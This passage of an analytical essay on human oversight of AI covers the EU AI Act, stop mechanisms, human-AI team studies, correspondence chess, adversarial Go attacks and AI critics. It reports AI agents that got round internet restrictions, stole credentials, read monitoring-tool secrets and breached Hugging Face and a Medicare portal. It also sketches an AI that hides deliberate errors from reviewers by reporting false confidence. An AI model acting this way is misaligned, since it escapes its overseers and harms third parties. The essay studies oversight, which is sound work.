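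The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in oversight measures or specify them for the organisation that uses it. That organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not clearly oblige it to carry out the measures the provider specifies. They also think it naive to assume that people can follow an AI agent's behaviour in real time and can always halt or undo its actions.

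None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Even then, many AI agents may fall outside the high-risk category.

Article 14 does more to preserve overseers' power to stop a system than their judgement about when to stop it. A provider can install a stop button once, but overseers need practice to stay competent, and the system itself may take that practice away. The World Economic Forum article therefore argues that rules should require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system, not just require a reviewer to be present.

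### Practising without AI

The same article proposes that people who work with AI should regularly do the job without it, as pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. The employer would have to organise this practice, because people who mean to practise tend to skip it when they have deadlines. Bainbridge had suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or having them train on a simulator if that was impractical. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

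A drill can test whether an organisation can carry on safely when it cannot use or trust its AI. At a chemical plant, for instance, managers could switch off the AI that recommends settings and sorts alarms, and measure how long the operators take to bring the plant under stable manual control. They might set a target of 30 minutes, then see whether the staff could keep the plant running safely for 72 hours. Before the drill, they would have to decide which warning signs should lead staff to switch off the AI, and who may do so without asking anyone. Afterwards, they could bring the AI back only as an adviser, with the operators still making the decisions and comparing them with its recommendations.

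Chemical plants have an advantage because they already have separate safety systems that shut equipment down when pressure or temperature passes a limit, whether or not anyone understands what the AI was doing. A software company has fewer safeguards of this kind. At Bashi AI, a drill without agents would probably slow development sharply, but it would also test whether the engineers could still find a fault without an agent pointing to it.

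Drills are a good way to test whether people can work without AI, but they don't test well whether people would realise that they needed to. In a drill, managers announce that the AI is off. In a real case of capture, the aids would still be running and appear helpful, and someone would have to decide to stop relying on them. A simulator also can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Because no set of procedures covers every emergency, Bainbridge proposed training operators in general strategies and giving them practice at solving problems with the information they have.

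### Stopping without understanding

People can control an AI in some ways without understanding it. They can withhold permissions, for example by never giving it a password or an internet connection. They can also cut its power or network access, stop a training run, or refuse to release a model.

To use these powers, people need to learn of the danger in time, have the authority to act, and have someone or something that will carry out their order. Stopping the system prevents the harm only if the total time they take to notice the problem, decide what to do and carry it out is less than the time the harm takes. Bainbridge applied much the same reasoning to industrial plants. If a failure takes several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is happening and shut the plant down, but if it takes only seconds, the response must be automatic. She wrote that people should not build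 the plant if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that someone must specify in advance which events will trigger an automatic stop, and an agent working in unfamiliar situations may cause harm in a way nobody listed. A person with a stop button can respond to something unexpected but is slower, and neither kind of stop can help once the agent has done something irreversible.

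Withholding a permission avoids much of the timing problem, because people make the decision before anything goes wrong. This works for code as well as passwords. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an open-source maintainer, who decides which changes enter a shared program, rejected malicious code from an AI agent. Such a rejection is enough if the code cannot enter without the maintainer's approval. But barriers can fail, as they did when OpenAI did not give internet access to many of the agents it was training in May and June 2026 and some of them obtained it anyway.

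People have more time to decide whether to release a model than to use any of their other powers, since a company can take weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI was delaying the release of its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. But refusing to release a model only protects people from what it would do after release. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so refusing to release it would not have prevented the attack.

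### What happened when people tried to stop

The July attack is the best-documented case of people trying to stop AI agents. The main outside target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got credentials for the site on 10 July, were running their own commands on its servers on 11 July, and had wide access to its systems by 12 July. People therefore had about a day to stop the attack before the agents had done much of the damage.

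OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs well before that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a team inside the company noticed agents using the internet without permission about a month before 27 June. On that date, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and the on-call staff investigated and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The staff knew that something was wrong and, as far as the account shows, could have stopped it, but they did not understand how serious it was. OpenAI later said that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. But the right alert is easier to pick out in hindsight, and security staff at a large company deal with many alerts that come to nothing.

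The next attempt to stop the agents succeeded only briefly. After an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident on 5 July. The team blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials, and rebuilt the affected server by 8 July. Agents regained internet access the same day, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders in charge of the response did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. They had the authority to act, and staff carried out their orders, but the orders dealt with only part of the problem. Shutting down a system therefore takes little intelligence once people know what to shut down, but working that out may take a good deal.

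Hugging Face had more success, and did not need to know who was attacking. Its staff closed the weakness that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company still did not know which model was behind the attack when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, and later deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI also stopped a training run in September after an agent in it got around limits on internet access.

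These cases are evidence against any claim that people can no longer stop an AI. They are much weaker evidence about whether people could stop an AI that outperformed them at everything, because these systems did not outperform people at everything and were not trying to stay switched on.

### Who noticed

People are slower at noticing than at stopping, and this is where they relied most on machines.

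| What happened | Who or what noticed | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents at OpenAI used the internet without permission in May | A team inside OpenAI | Late May |
| Suspicious activity on OpenAI's network in June | A monitoring tool | 27 June |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 10 to 12 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection | By 16 July |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, 13 to 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | 19 July |
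| Access to an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI's later review of its records | By 12 August |

Hugging Face uses language models to sort through security data and separate real warnings from routine activity. Its staff learned of the attack because this system connected several signals. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team and AI agents with detecting and stopping the attack. The team succeeded with AI tools, so this case cannot show what it would have noticed without them. The attack had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

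On 20 July, OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and four days after Hugging Face made the attack public. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. OpenAI says the alert that led to the discovery came from its own monitoring and concerned its own systems. National Law Review's account is that the developer noticed nothing until a target began tracking the attack, which leaves out the warnings of May and June.

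The monitoring tool was not secure from the agents either. Axios reports that they could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the tool's sensors. A company that wants to keep one trustworthy source of information would have to store its credentials where the agents can't read them.

The Medicare case took much longer. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public data in the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September. The agency's staff found the message the next afternoon, during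 a daily check of an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.

By the Australian dates, 84 days passed between the breach and someone at the agency reading about it. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and its email then sat unread for about a day and a half. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay, but the later ones came from human decisions and routines. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he apologised and said OpenAI had learned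 to inform people even when it had only partial information.

Kwon also described the breach as "not super sophisticated", but Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. An AI can escape notice without being smarter than people if nobody is looking in the right place. This weakens unaided oversight today, but it also means that some of the failures of 2026 had ordinary causes that organisations can fix without matching the AI's intelligence.

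### Reading the records

After an incident, investigators have to find out what happened, which is very hard to do without AI because there is so much text to read. Hugging Face's record of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. One person spending a minute on each would need about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. A team could read them all in several days, but Hugging Face's AI agents did the analysis in hours.

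Hugging Face could not use the AI it had first chosen. It had to submit real attack commands for analysis, and the safety filters on commercial models blocked them because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an attack. Without one, a team could have to work without AI in an emergency, even if no AI had taken control of its tools.

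OpenAI's records were far larger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and collected about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, together about as long as 10,000 novels. If a novel takes eight hours to read, one person would need about 40 working years to read all the transcripts. In six eight-hour days, three people could have read the equivalent of 18 novels, or about 0.2 percent of the total.

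So the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a smaller part in the attack. Some of their reports were too charitable. One agent did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. Another suggested that even this account might be overstated, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", a reference to the unauthorised message board that the attacking agents used.

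Albergotti takes this as evidence that people cannot rely on AI to protect them from AI, which seems too strong, given that Hugging Face caught the attack with AI. The human investigators did spot the excuses, but their understanding was limited. *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the AI's analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The investigators checked the most important claims by hand and asked the agents to present their evidence in a way a person could follow. Even so, until almost the end they missed parts of the story that they now consider central.

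Checking an AI's claims by hand does not reveal what the AI left out, a limit Manji also saw in code review. Sloan worries that a model could read everything and report finding nothing, which would leave the investigator with no passage to check. He adds that people who read documents themselves come away with new questions, while an AI mostly answers the ones it was asked.

Investigators who distrusted their AI could still read passages chosen at random from the records. If 1 percent contained signs of misconduct, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only one passage in 100,000 did, the chance would be about 0.3 percent. Unaided people can therefore detect widespread misconduct, provided they recognise it when they read it, but they would almost certainly miss a single decisive act.

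## What a person adds to a more capable machine

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read only a tiny part of the records, and the AI agents that read the rest sometimes misjudged what they found. Having people and AI check the records together would not necessarily work better than relying on either one, although many plans for overseeing superhuman AI assume that it would. On average across more than 100 experiments, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The AI was better than the people at some of the tasks and worse at others.

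One of these experiments asked people to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. People working alone were right 55 percent of the time, little better than guessing, and the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's prediction before deciding were right 69 percent of the time. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, would count this as human augmentation, because people did better with the AI than without it, but not as human-AI synergy, which requires the team to beat both the person and the AI. Using the AI's predictions without the people would have given more accurate answers.

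The researchers also tried the same set-up on photographs of birds. The AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time, and the two together showed synergy, reaching 90 percent.

Augmentation is not enough for a meaningful contribution to oversight, because it measures how much the AI helps the person. To pass the removal test, the person must improve on what the AI does alone. If the people in the hotel experiment had been overseers, removing them would have raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. When the AI is the better judge, a person passes the removal test on accuracy only if there is synergy.

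### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, errors and quality, so they converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), with a slight correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on an exam is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

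On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average team would score 6.4 points above the person but 2.3 points below the better of the two.

The team beat both the person and the AI when the person was better alone (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95 percent of the set-ups, the AI gave input and the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. The people looking at birds could spot many of the AI's mistakes, but those reading hotel reviews had little basis for overruling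 it.

An AI that is superhuman at a task outperforms a human working alone by definition, so −0.54 is a better guide to its oversight than the overall average. The type of task also matters. Teams did worse than their better member alone when choosing between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), but not when creating something, such as a text or an image (0.19, not significantly different from zero). Much of oversight is choosing between fixed options, such as approving or blocking a change to a program.

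But the average describes teams in which both partners attempt the whole task and the person has the last word. Only three of the experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Those teams averaged a *g* of 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they could easily have done worse than the better partner alone.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the teams. Even if a person and an AI are equally good, luck will put one of them ahead in any one experiment, and the team then has to beat the lucky score. This bias matters most when the two are close in ability, so it is unlikely to explain the losses in experiments where the AI was far ahead.

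Results also varied a lot between experiments, and 97.7 percent of that variation came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance (a measure called *I*²). The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor predictor of how any particular team would do, and some teams did better than either partner alone.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that most of these experiments predate today's leading language models and often used much simpler systems. An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), addresses part of this problem with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none included in the earlier analysis. People with an AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams again did worse than the better partner alone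 (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). That interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the loss may not have grown, but it persists with newer AI.

Fewer than one in ten of the comparisons measured the AI alone. The rest can show whether an AI helps people, but not whether the AI would do as well without them.

In the update, teams that divided the work did better on both augmentation and synergy. This might be because dividing the work helps, or because the researchers who tried it chose tasks that suited it. The update is some of the best evidence on what people add to AI, but AI agents did nearly all the work for it, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues spot-checked 30 papers at each of three stages and had an AI from a different family of models check more, but they warn that the two kinds of model may make similar errors.

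### When a weaker judge still helps

A person who is worse than the AI overall can still improve the result if they handle only the cases where the AI is weak. Suppose an AI is confident about 80 percent of cases and right on 99 percent of those. It is right on 79 percent of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 95 percent. If a person who is right 85 percent of the time takes over the uncertain cases, overall accuracy rises to 96.2 percent.

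The change in accuracy is *s*(*h* − *m*), where *s* is the share of cases the person handles, and *h* and *m* are the person's and the AI's accuracy on those cases. Here it is 0.2 × (85 − 79), or 1.2 percentage points. The person's accuracy on the other 80 percent doesn't matter, because they never see those cases.

Now suppose the AI improves and is right on 90 percent of the uncertain cases, so that it scores 97.2 percent by itself. If those cases still go to the person, who performs as well as before, the team still scores 96.2 percent, one percentage point less than the AI alone. Managers could not detect this loss from the team's results and would have to test the AI alone to find it.

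They could then give the person fewer cases. Suppose the AI is now 95 percent right on three-quarters of the uncertain cases and only 75 percent right on the rest, which make up 5 percent of all cases. If the person is still 85 percent right on that 5 percent, sending them only those cases raises overall accuracy to 97.7 percent. The person reviews a quarter as many cases as before and still adds 0.5 points, down from 1.2.

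A person who lowers overall accuracy can still pass the removal test by preventing a few serious mistakes. But they can help only if they get some cases right that the AI gets wrong. The number of such cases depends on how strongly the person's errors correlate with the AI's. The correlation is 0 if their errors are independent and higher if they tend to be wrong on the same cases. The table shows the effect of this correlation when an AI is wrong on 5 percent of cases and a person on 15 percent.

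| Correlation of their errors | Both wrong | Only the AI wrong | Only the person wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.75% | 4.25% | 14.25% |
| 0.3 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 11.9% |
| 0.55 (the most possible here) | 5% | 0% | 10% |

If the person's errors are independent of the AI's, the person could in principle correct most of the AI's mistakes. That share falls below two-fifths when the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and to zero at the maximum correlation. Even with independent errors, the AI is right in 77 percent of the cases where the two disagree, so always siding with the person would do more harm than good. The team therefore needs some sign of when to side with the person. Confidence can provide that sign if each judge tends to be surer when right than when wrong.

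*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) sets out a general condition for combining the judgments of two judges, who each give an answer and a level of confidence. Some rule for turning these into one decision beats the better judge if and only if the correlation between the judges' errors is below a threshold. For two equally accurate judges who do barely better than chance on yes-or-no questions, the threshold is roughly their accuracy, or a little over 0.5.

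That figure should not be applied to more accurate judges. For two judges of equal accuracy *a*, the paper's approximate formula for the threshold becomes *a*²/(1 − *a*), which passes 1 once accuracy reaches about 62 percent, and no correlation can be higher than 1. The paper nevertheless uses a threshold of 0.8 for judges who are 80 percent accurate. It also claims that nearly perfect judges need almost no correlation between their errors, although the formula's threshold rises with accuracy. According to a footnote, the threshold for accurate or unequal judges also depends on how well each judge's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

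The general pattern has better support than the formula. Guo and colleagues studied 4,000 pairings of people with AI models that sorted images into 16 categories. Pairs below the predicted threshold, about 0.2 for this task, gained 4.2 percentage points on average over their better member. Pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which was not significantly different from zero. The condition applies only when someone combines finished answers, because two judges who discuss a case may reach an answer neither would have given alone.

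Judges often make correlated errors because they rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has some information and then receives an AI's recommendation. The person treats the recommendation as independent even when the AI has used much of the same information, and so counts the shared information twice. An overseer would make the same mistake by treating a copied alarm as a second, independent one.

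In the model, the effect of the AI's advice depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If the person has little of it, the advice helps, and at first the two do better together than either would alone. If the person has a moderate amount, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a stronger AI improves them. If the person has most of it, advice is never the best arrangement, and the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone. In all three cases, the AI eventually does best alone if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using it.

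This result comes from a model, and real people may learn to discount advice that repeats what they know. But it suggests that overseers should spend their time finding information the AI doesn't have. For example, a mayor who phones some crime victims may add more than one who rereads the AI's crime report.

### Checking facts with an AI

AI developers need to check whether statements written by an AI are true. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried using an AI fact-checker for this task and sending the cases it was uncertain about to people. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. The fact-checker ran 50 times on each sentence, each time breaking it into claims, searching the web, picking out quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. Its most common verdict became its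 answer, and the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict became its confidence.

The AI was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences. People recruited online were right on 75.1 percent individually and 80.6 percent when several of them voted. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the people's vote 71.3 percent. Using the vote for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. The formula above gives the same 1.6-point gain, since the people handled 14.6 percent of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate on them.

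The researchers chose the 62 percent cut-off from those that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain is probably a little larger than it would be on new ones. But a range of other cut-offs also gave better results than the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on this particular one.

They then gave people an AI assistant for the hard sentences, although it was less accurate on those sentences than the people themselves. Different groups saw different parts of the assistant's work, and the most useful version showed only the search results and quotations. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, this version raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. On sentences the AI had judged wrongly, their accuracy did not change significantly (61.5 percent without help and 64 percent with it).

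People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right on 86 percent of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly. But they did significantly worse than unaided people where the AI was wrong, so they were no more accurate overall. People also relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence without its reasoning. Showing the verdict alone did not make people significantly less accurate where the AI was wrong. Neither did showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate, but this did not make people more accurate where the AI was right.

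When people saw only the evidence, their vote on the hard sentences was right 84.5 percent of the time, and overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent. Practice may explain some of the improvement over 89.3 percent, because people from earlier rounds could take part again, while the unaided answers used for comparison came from the first round. In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7 percent of all the sentences, up from 75.1 percent. In that round, the evidence made no measurable difference, and people shown everything the AI had produced were significantly less accurate than people given no help. Sending the uncertain sentences to unaided people was still more accurate than using the AI alone, reaching 90.3 percent.

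This is encouraging for human oversight, because the people improved on an AI that was better than they were. But the AI was only better than people recruited online, not the best human fact-checkers, and the researchers used ratings from high-quality human checkers as the correct answers. If an AI were superhuman at checking facts, nobody could mark its answers this way, so it would be much harder to know which cases to give to people.

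### Chess teams

Chess shows what can happen to the human contribution as machines improve. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov recalls in his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. He was better at calculating moves, but that was of little use when both players had a machine to do it.

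Freestyle chess tournaments let people enter with any mix of players and computers. Kasparov describes one held online in 2005. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs running three computers at once won. He credits their skill at directing the computers to look deeper into particular positions, and concludes that a good way of working with a computer can matter more than a strong player or a strong machine.

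This tournament, which people often cite as evidence that a person with an AI beats an AI alone, took place at about the time that chess programs became clearly stronger than the best people. A better test is correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the main federation lets them use such programs.

In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), the American correspondence player Wolff Morrow explains how he worked with an engine. He would play out its suggested plans, judge the resulting positions, go back for alternatives, and make the engine analyze moves that neither he nor the engine had examined. Sometimes he grouped the possible moves by piece, looking at all the knight moves, then all the bishop moves. He did not always choose the move the engine rated highest. Morrow, who had been using the same computer for ten years, thought that a player with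 a powerful computer could get a fairly good rating by copying the engine's moves, but could not reach the top.

He also expected draws to become more common until a careful player could always avoid losing. The Correspondence Chess League of America has published results for the first 32 world championship finals. Gian-Maria Tani, who oversees title tournaments for the International Correspondence Chess Federation, covers the next two in two reports, both titled *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025; Tani, 2026).

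| World final | Years | Games drawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 68% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |
| 34th | 2024– | All games finished by August 2026 (54% of the total) |

Even these figures overstate how competitive recent finals were. In the 32nd, the last-placed player had 13 of the 17 losses. In the 33rd, according to Tani, the only ten wins resulted from the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion, and ten players shared the title. These results give no sign that any player in that final outplayed another.

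The draws do not prove that people add nothing. Good play by both sides in chess may lead to a draw, in which case neither a skilled person nor a better engine could do much to change the result. The finals also do not include an engine playing without a person. To measure what people add, the federation could enter one that always played its first choice, with the same time and computing power as everyone else. If it scored as well as the leading players, their work would be making no difference to the results.

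Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, thinks people can still find plans that engines miss. In a 119-move game against Sergey Osipov, he spent 38 moves forcing his opponent to advance one pawn a single square, a sequence he believed no computer would find. He may be right, but the game ended in a draw. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he writes that new, very powerful neural-network engines have changed everything. In 2018, Morrow had doubted that such engines would catch up with what correspondence players had learned.

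Players now worry about how the draws affect the game. ChessBase's *Correspondence Chess* warns that hard work seems less worthwhile when it almost always ends in a draw. Readers of ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* discuss a scoring system that would split the points 3–1 in some drawn games where one side has more material. This system might reveal small differences in skill that draws now hide, but not whether those differences came from the players or their engines.

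Chess teams therefore offer only limited hope for overseers. People clearly helped machines in 2005, but 20 years later their help is hard to detect in the top tournament's results. A chess player has no private information to add, because the rules never change and the engine has access to the whole board, but an overseer may have information about the world that an AI lacks. People can also learn from a stronger machine, and some grandmasters have learned chess concepts that researchers extracted from one.

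### Beating a superhuman Go program

An AI can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that a person can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. Their program lost to human amateurs, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

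It won by leading KataGo into a particular mistake. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them completely. The program let KataGo form a large ring around one of the program's own groups, and then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the ring, though even a fairly ordinary player would have seen the danger.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the trick. The Financial Times reported in *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI* (2023) that he used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. Knowing the program's weakness let him beat a superhuman opponent against which he would normally have had almost no chance.

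But people playing KataGo in the usual way had not found this weakness. The researchers found it by training another program on a very large number of games. Pelrine's victory is therefore little evidence of what unaided judgement can discover, but better evidence that people can understand and use a weakness that a trusted tool has found. The researchers could also practise against a fixed copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats. People would have that advantage over a new AI only if its developers let them test it first.

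The weakness has been hard to repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: examples of the trick that KataGo's developers had added to its training, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the old attacks, but the researchers then trained new attackers that beat the defended programs in 78 to 91 percent of games, mostly with variations on the same trick.

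Such weaknesses could help people who need to defeat a superhuman AI, but they also make it riskier to rely on one for protection. If developers cannot fully repair a known weakness in a game with simple rules, AI systems that check other AI systems probably have weaknesses too, and a misaligned AI could look for them. Jain and colleagues give this risk as one reason to keep people in oversight. People and AI systems tend to have different weaknesses, so an AI that had learned to fool an AI checker might still fail to fool a person. The Go results support the claim that AI systems have strange weaknesses, but the experiments did not test whether adding a person would have stopped the attacks.

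### When the AI hides its uncertainty

Nearly all of these experiments used an AI that was not trying to mislead anyone. The AI that judged hotel reviews, the fact-checker and the image classifiers all made mistakes, but they did not choose which mistakes to make or try to hide them. A misaligned AI might give wrong answers mainly where they served its goals, and could try to make those answers look right.

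Giving the uncertain cases to people also requires the AI to report its uncertainty accurately. AI systems often fail to do this even when they have no intention to deceive. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which language models mostly reported confidence between 80 and 100 percent, whether or not they were right. Guo and colleagues accept that their results may not hold for such overconfident models. Google DeepMind's researchers partly avoided the problem by measuring how often the AI gave the same verdict over 50 runs instead of asking how sure it was. But an AI that intended to mislead them could have given the same false verdict every time.

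Suppose the AI from the routing example, which is right on 99 percent of its confident cases, handles 10,000 cases and passes the 2,000 uncertain ones to a person. It deliberately gives wrong answers in ten cases and reports that it is confident about them, so the person never sees them. Overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, which nobody is likely to notice.

The person could also check a random 5 percent of the 8,000 confident cases. Those 400 checks would have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of the ten errors. If the person is right 85 percent of the time on these cases too, the chance that they would see at least one error and recognise it is about 35 percent. But they would also wrongly reject about 60 of the AI's correct answers. Colleagues who had seen the AI turn out to be right in nearly all of those disputes might well side with it even when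 the person had found a real error.

A person would do better to check every case where one wrong answer could cause severe harm, as long as people rather than the AI decide which cases those are.

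## Judging AI work with critics, debates and checkable proofs

After choosing which cases to check, people still need a way to check them when the AI knows more than they do. Researchers have proposed giving people a second AI that looks for faults in an answer, a pair of AIs that argue for opposite answers, or a proof that a simple program can verify. All three methods depend on the idea that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it.

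Some answers are easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 works. AI systems also seem to be better at checking answers than finding them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five language models on hard programming and logic problems. The models solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems, but correctly judged whether a finished answer was right 76 to 91 percent of the time. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because guessing gets about half of yes-or-no judgements right but solves almost no programming problems.

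Other work is much harder to check. One failing example shows that a program has a fault, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every way it could fail. Checking a ten-year plan for a city requires either waiting ten years or predicting the plan's effects, which is most of the work of making it. An AI can also hide a flaw by choosing an answer in which the flaw is hard to find. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which language models often failed to refute subtly faulty programs, even on problems they could solve from scratch.

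Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect supervision to become harder as AI systems pull further ahead of their overseers. Their plan for Google DeepMind therefore gives AI part of the work of overseeing sufficiently powerful systems. Applying the removal test to judging then means asking whether an AI judge would do as well in the person's place.

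### A critic that looks for faults

A critic gives the reviewer a list of suspected faults in the AI's answer. The reviewer checks each one, rejects the false ones, adds any the critic missed, and decides whether to accept the answer. This replaces an open-ended search for faults with specific claims, some of which take only a minute to check.

OpenAI tested the idea on computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4, to find faults in code that ChatGPT had written. One task asked for a function that would open files only inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that another folder whose name started the same way would pass the check, and that a link inside /safedir could lead outside it. A reviewer who had missed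 the first fault could confirm it by trying a folder called /safedir2.

To train the critic, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The contractors then rated different critiques of the altered code, and the critic learned to write critiques they would rate highly. Training on human approval like this can teach a model merely to sound right, but here the raters knew about at least one real bug in each altered program, so a critique that missed it was less likely to impress them.

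The researchers then compared reviews by contractors alone, by the critic alone, and by contractors who started from the critic's draft. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, human judges preferred the critic's reviews to the contractors' 63 percent of the time.

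Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, but reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. They mostly kept or deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. The critic could catch more bugs by writing a longer list, but then more of the list was wrong. The teams made fewer false claims than the critic alone at any setting that was equally thorough. The critic's drafts had already been through an automated search that scored 28 candidates for each answer, so the people improved on drafts that a machine had already filtered.

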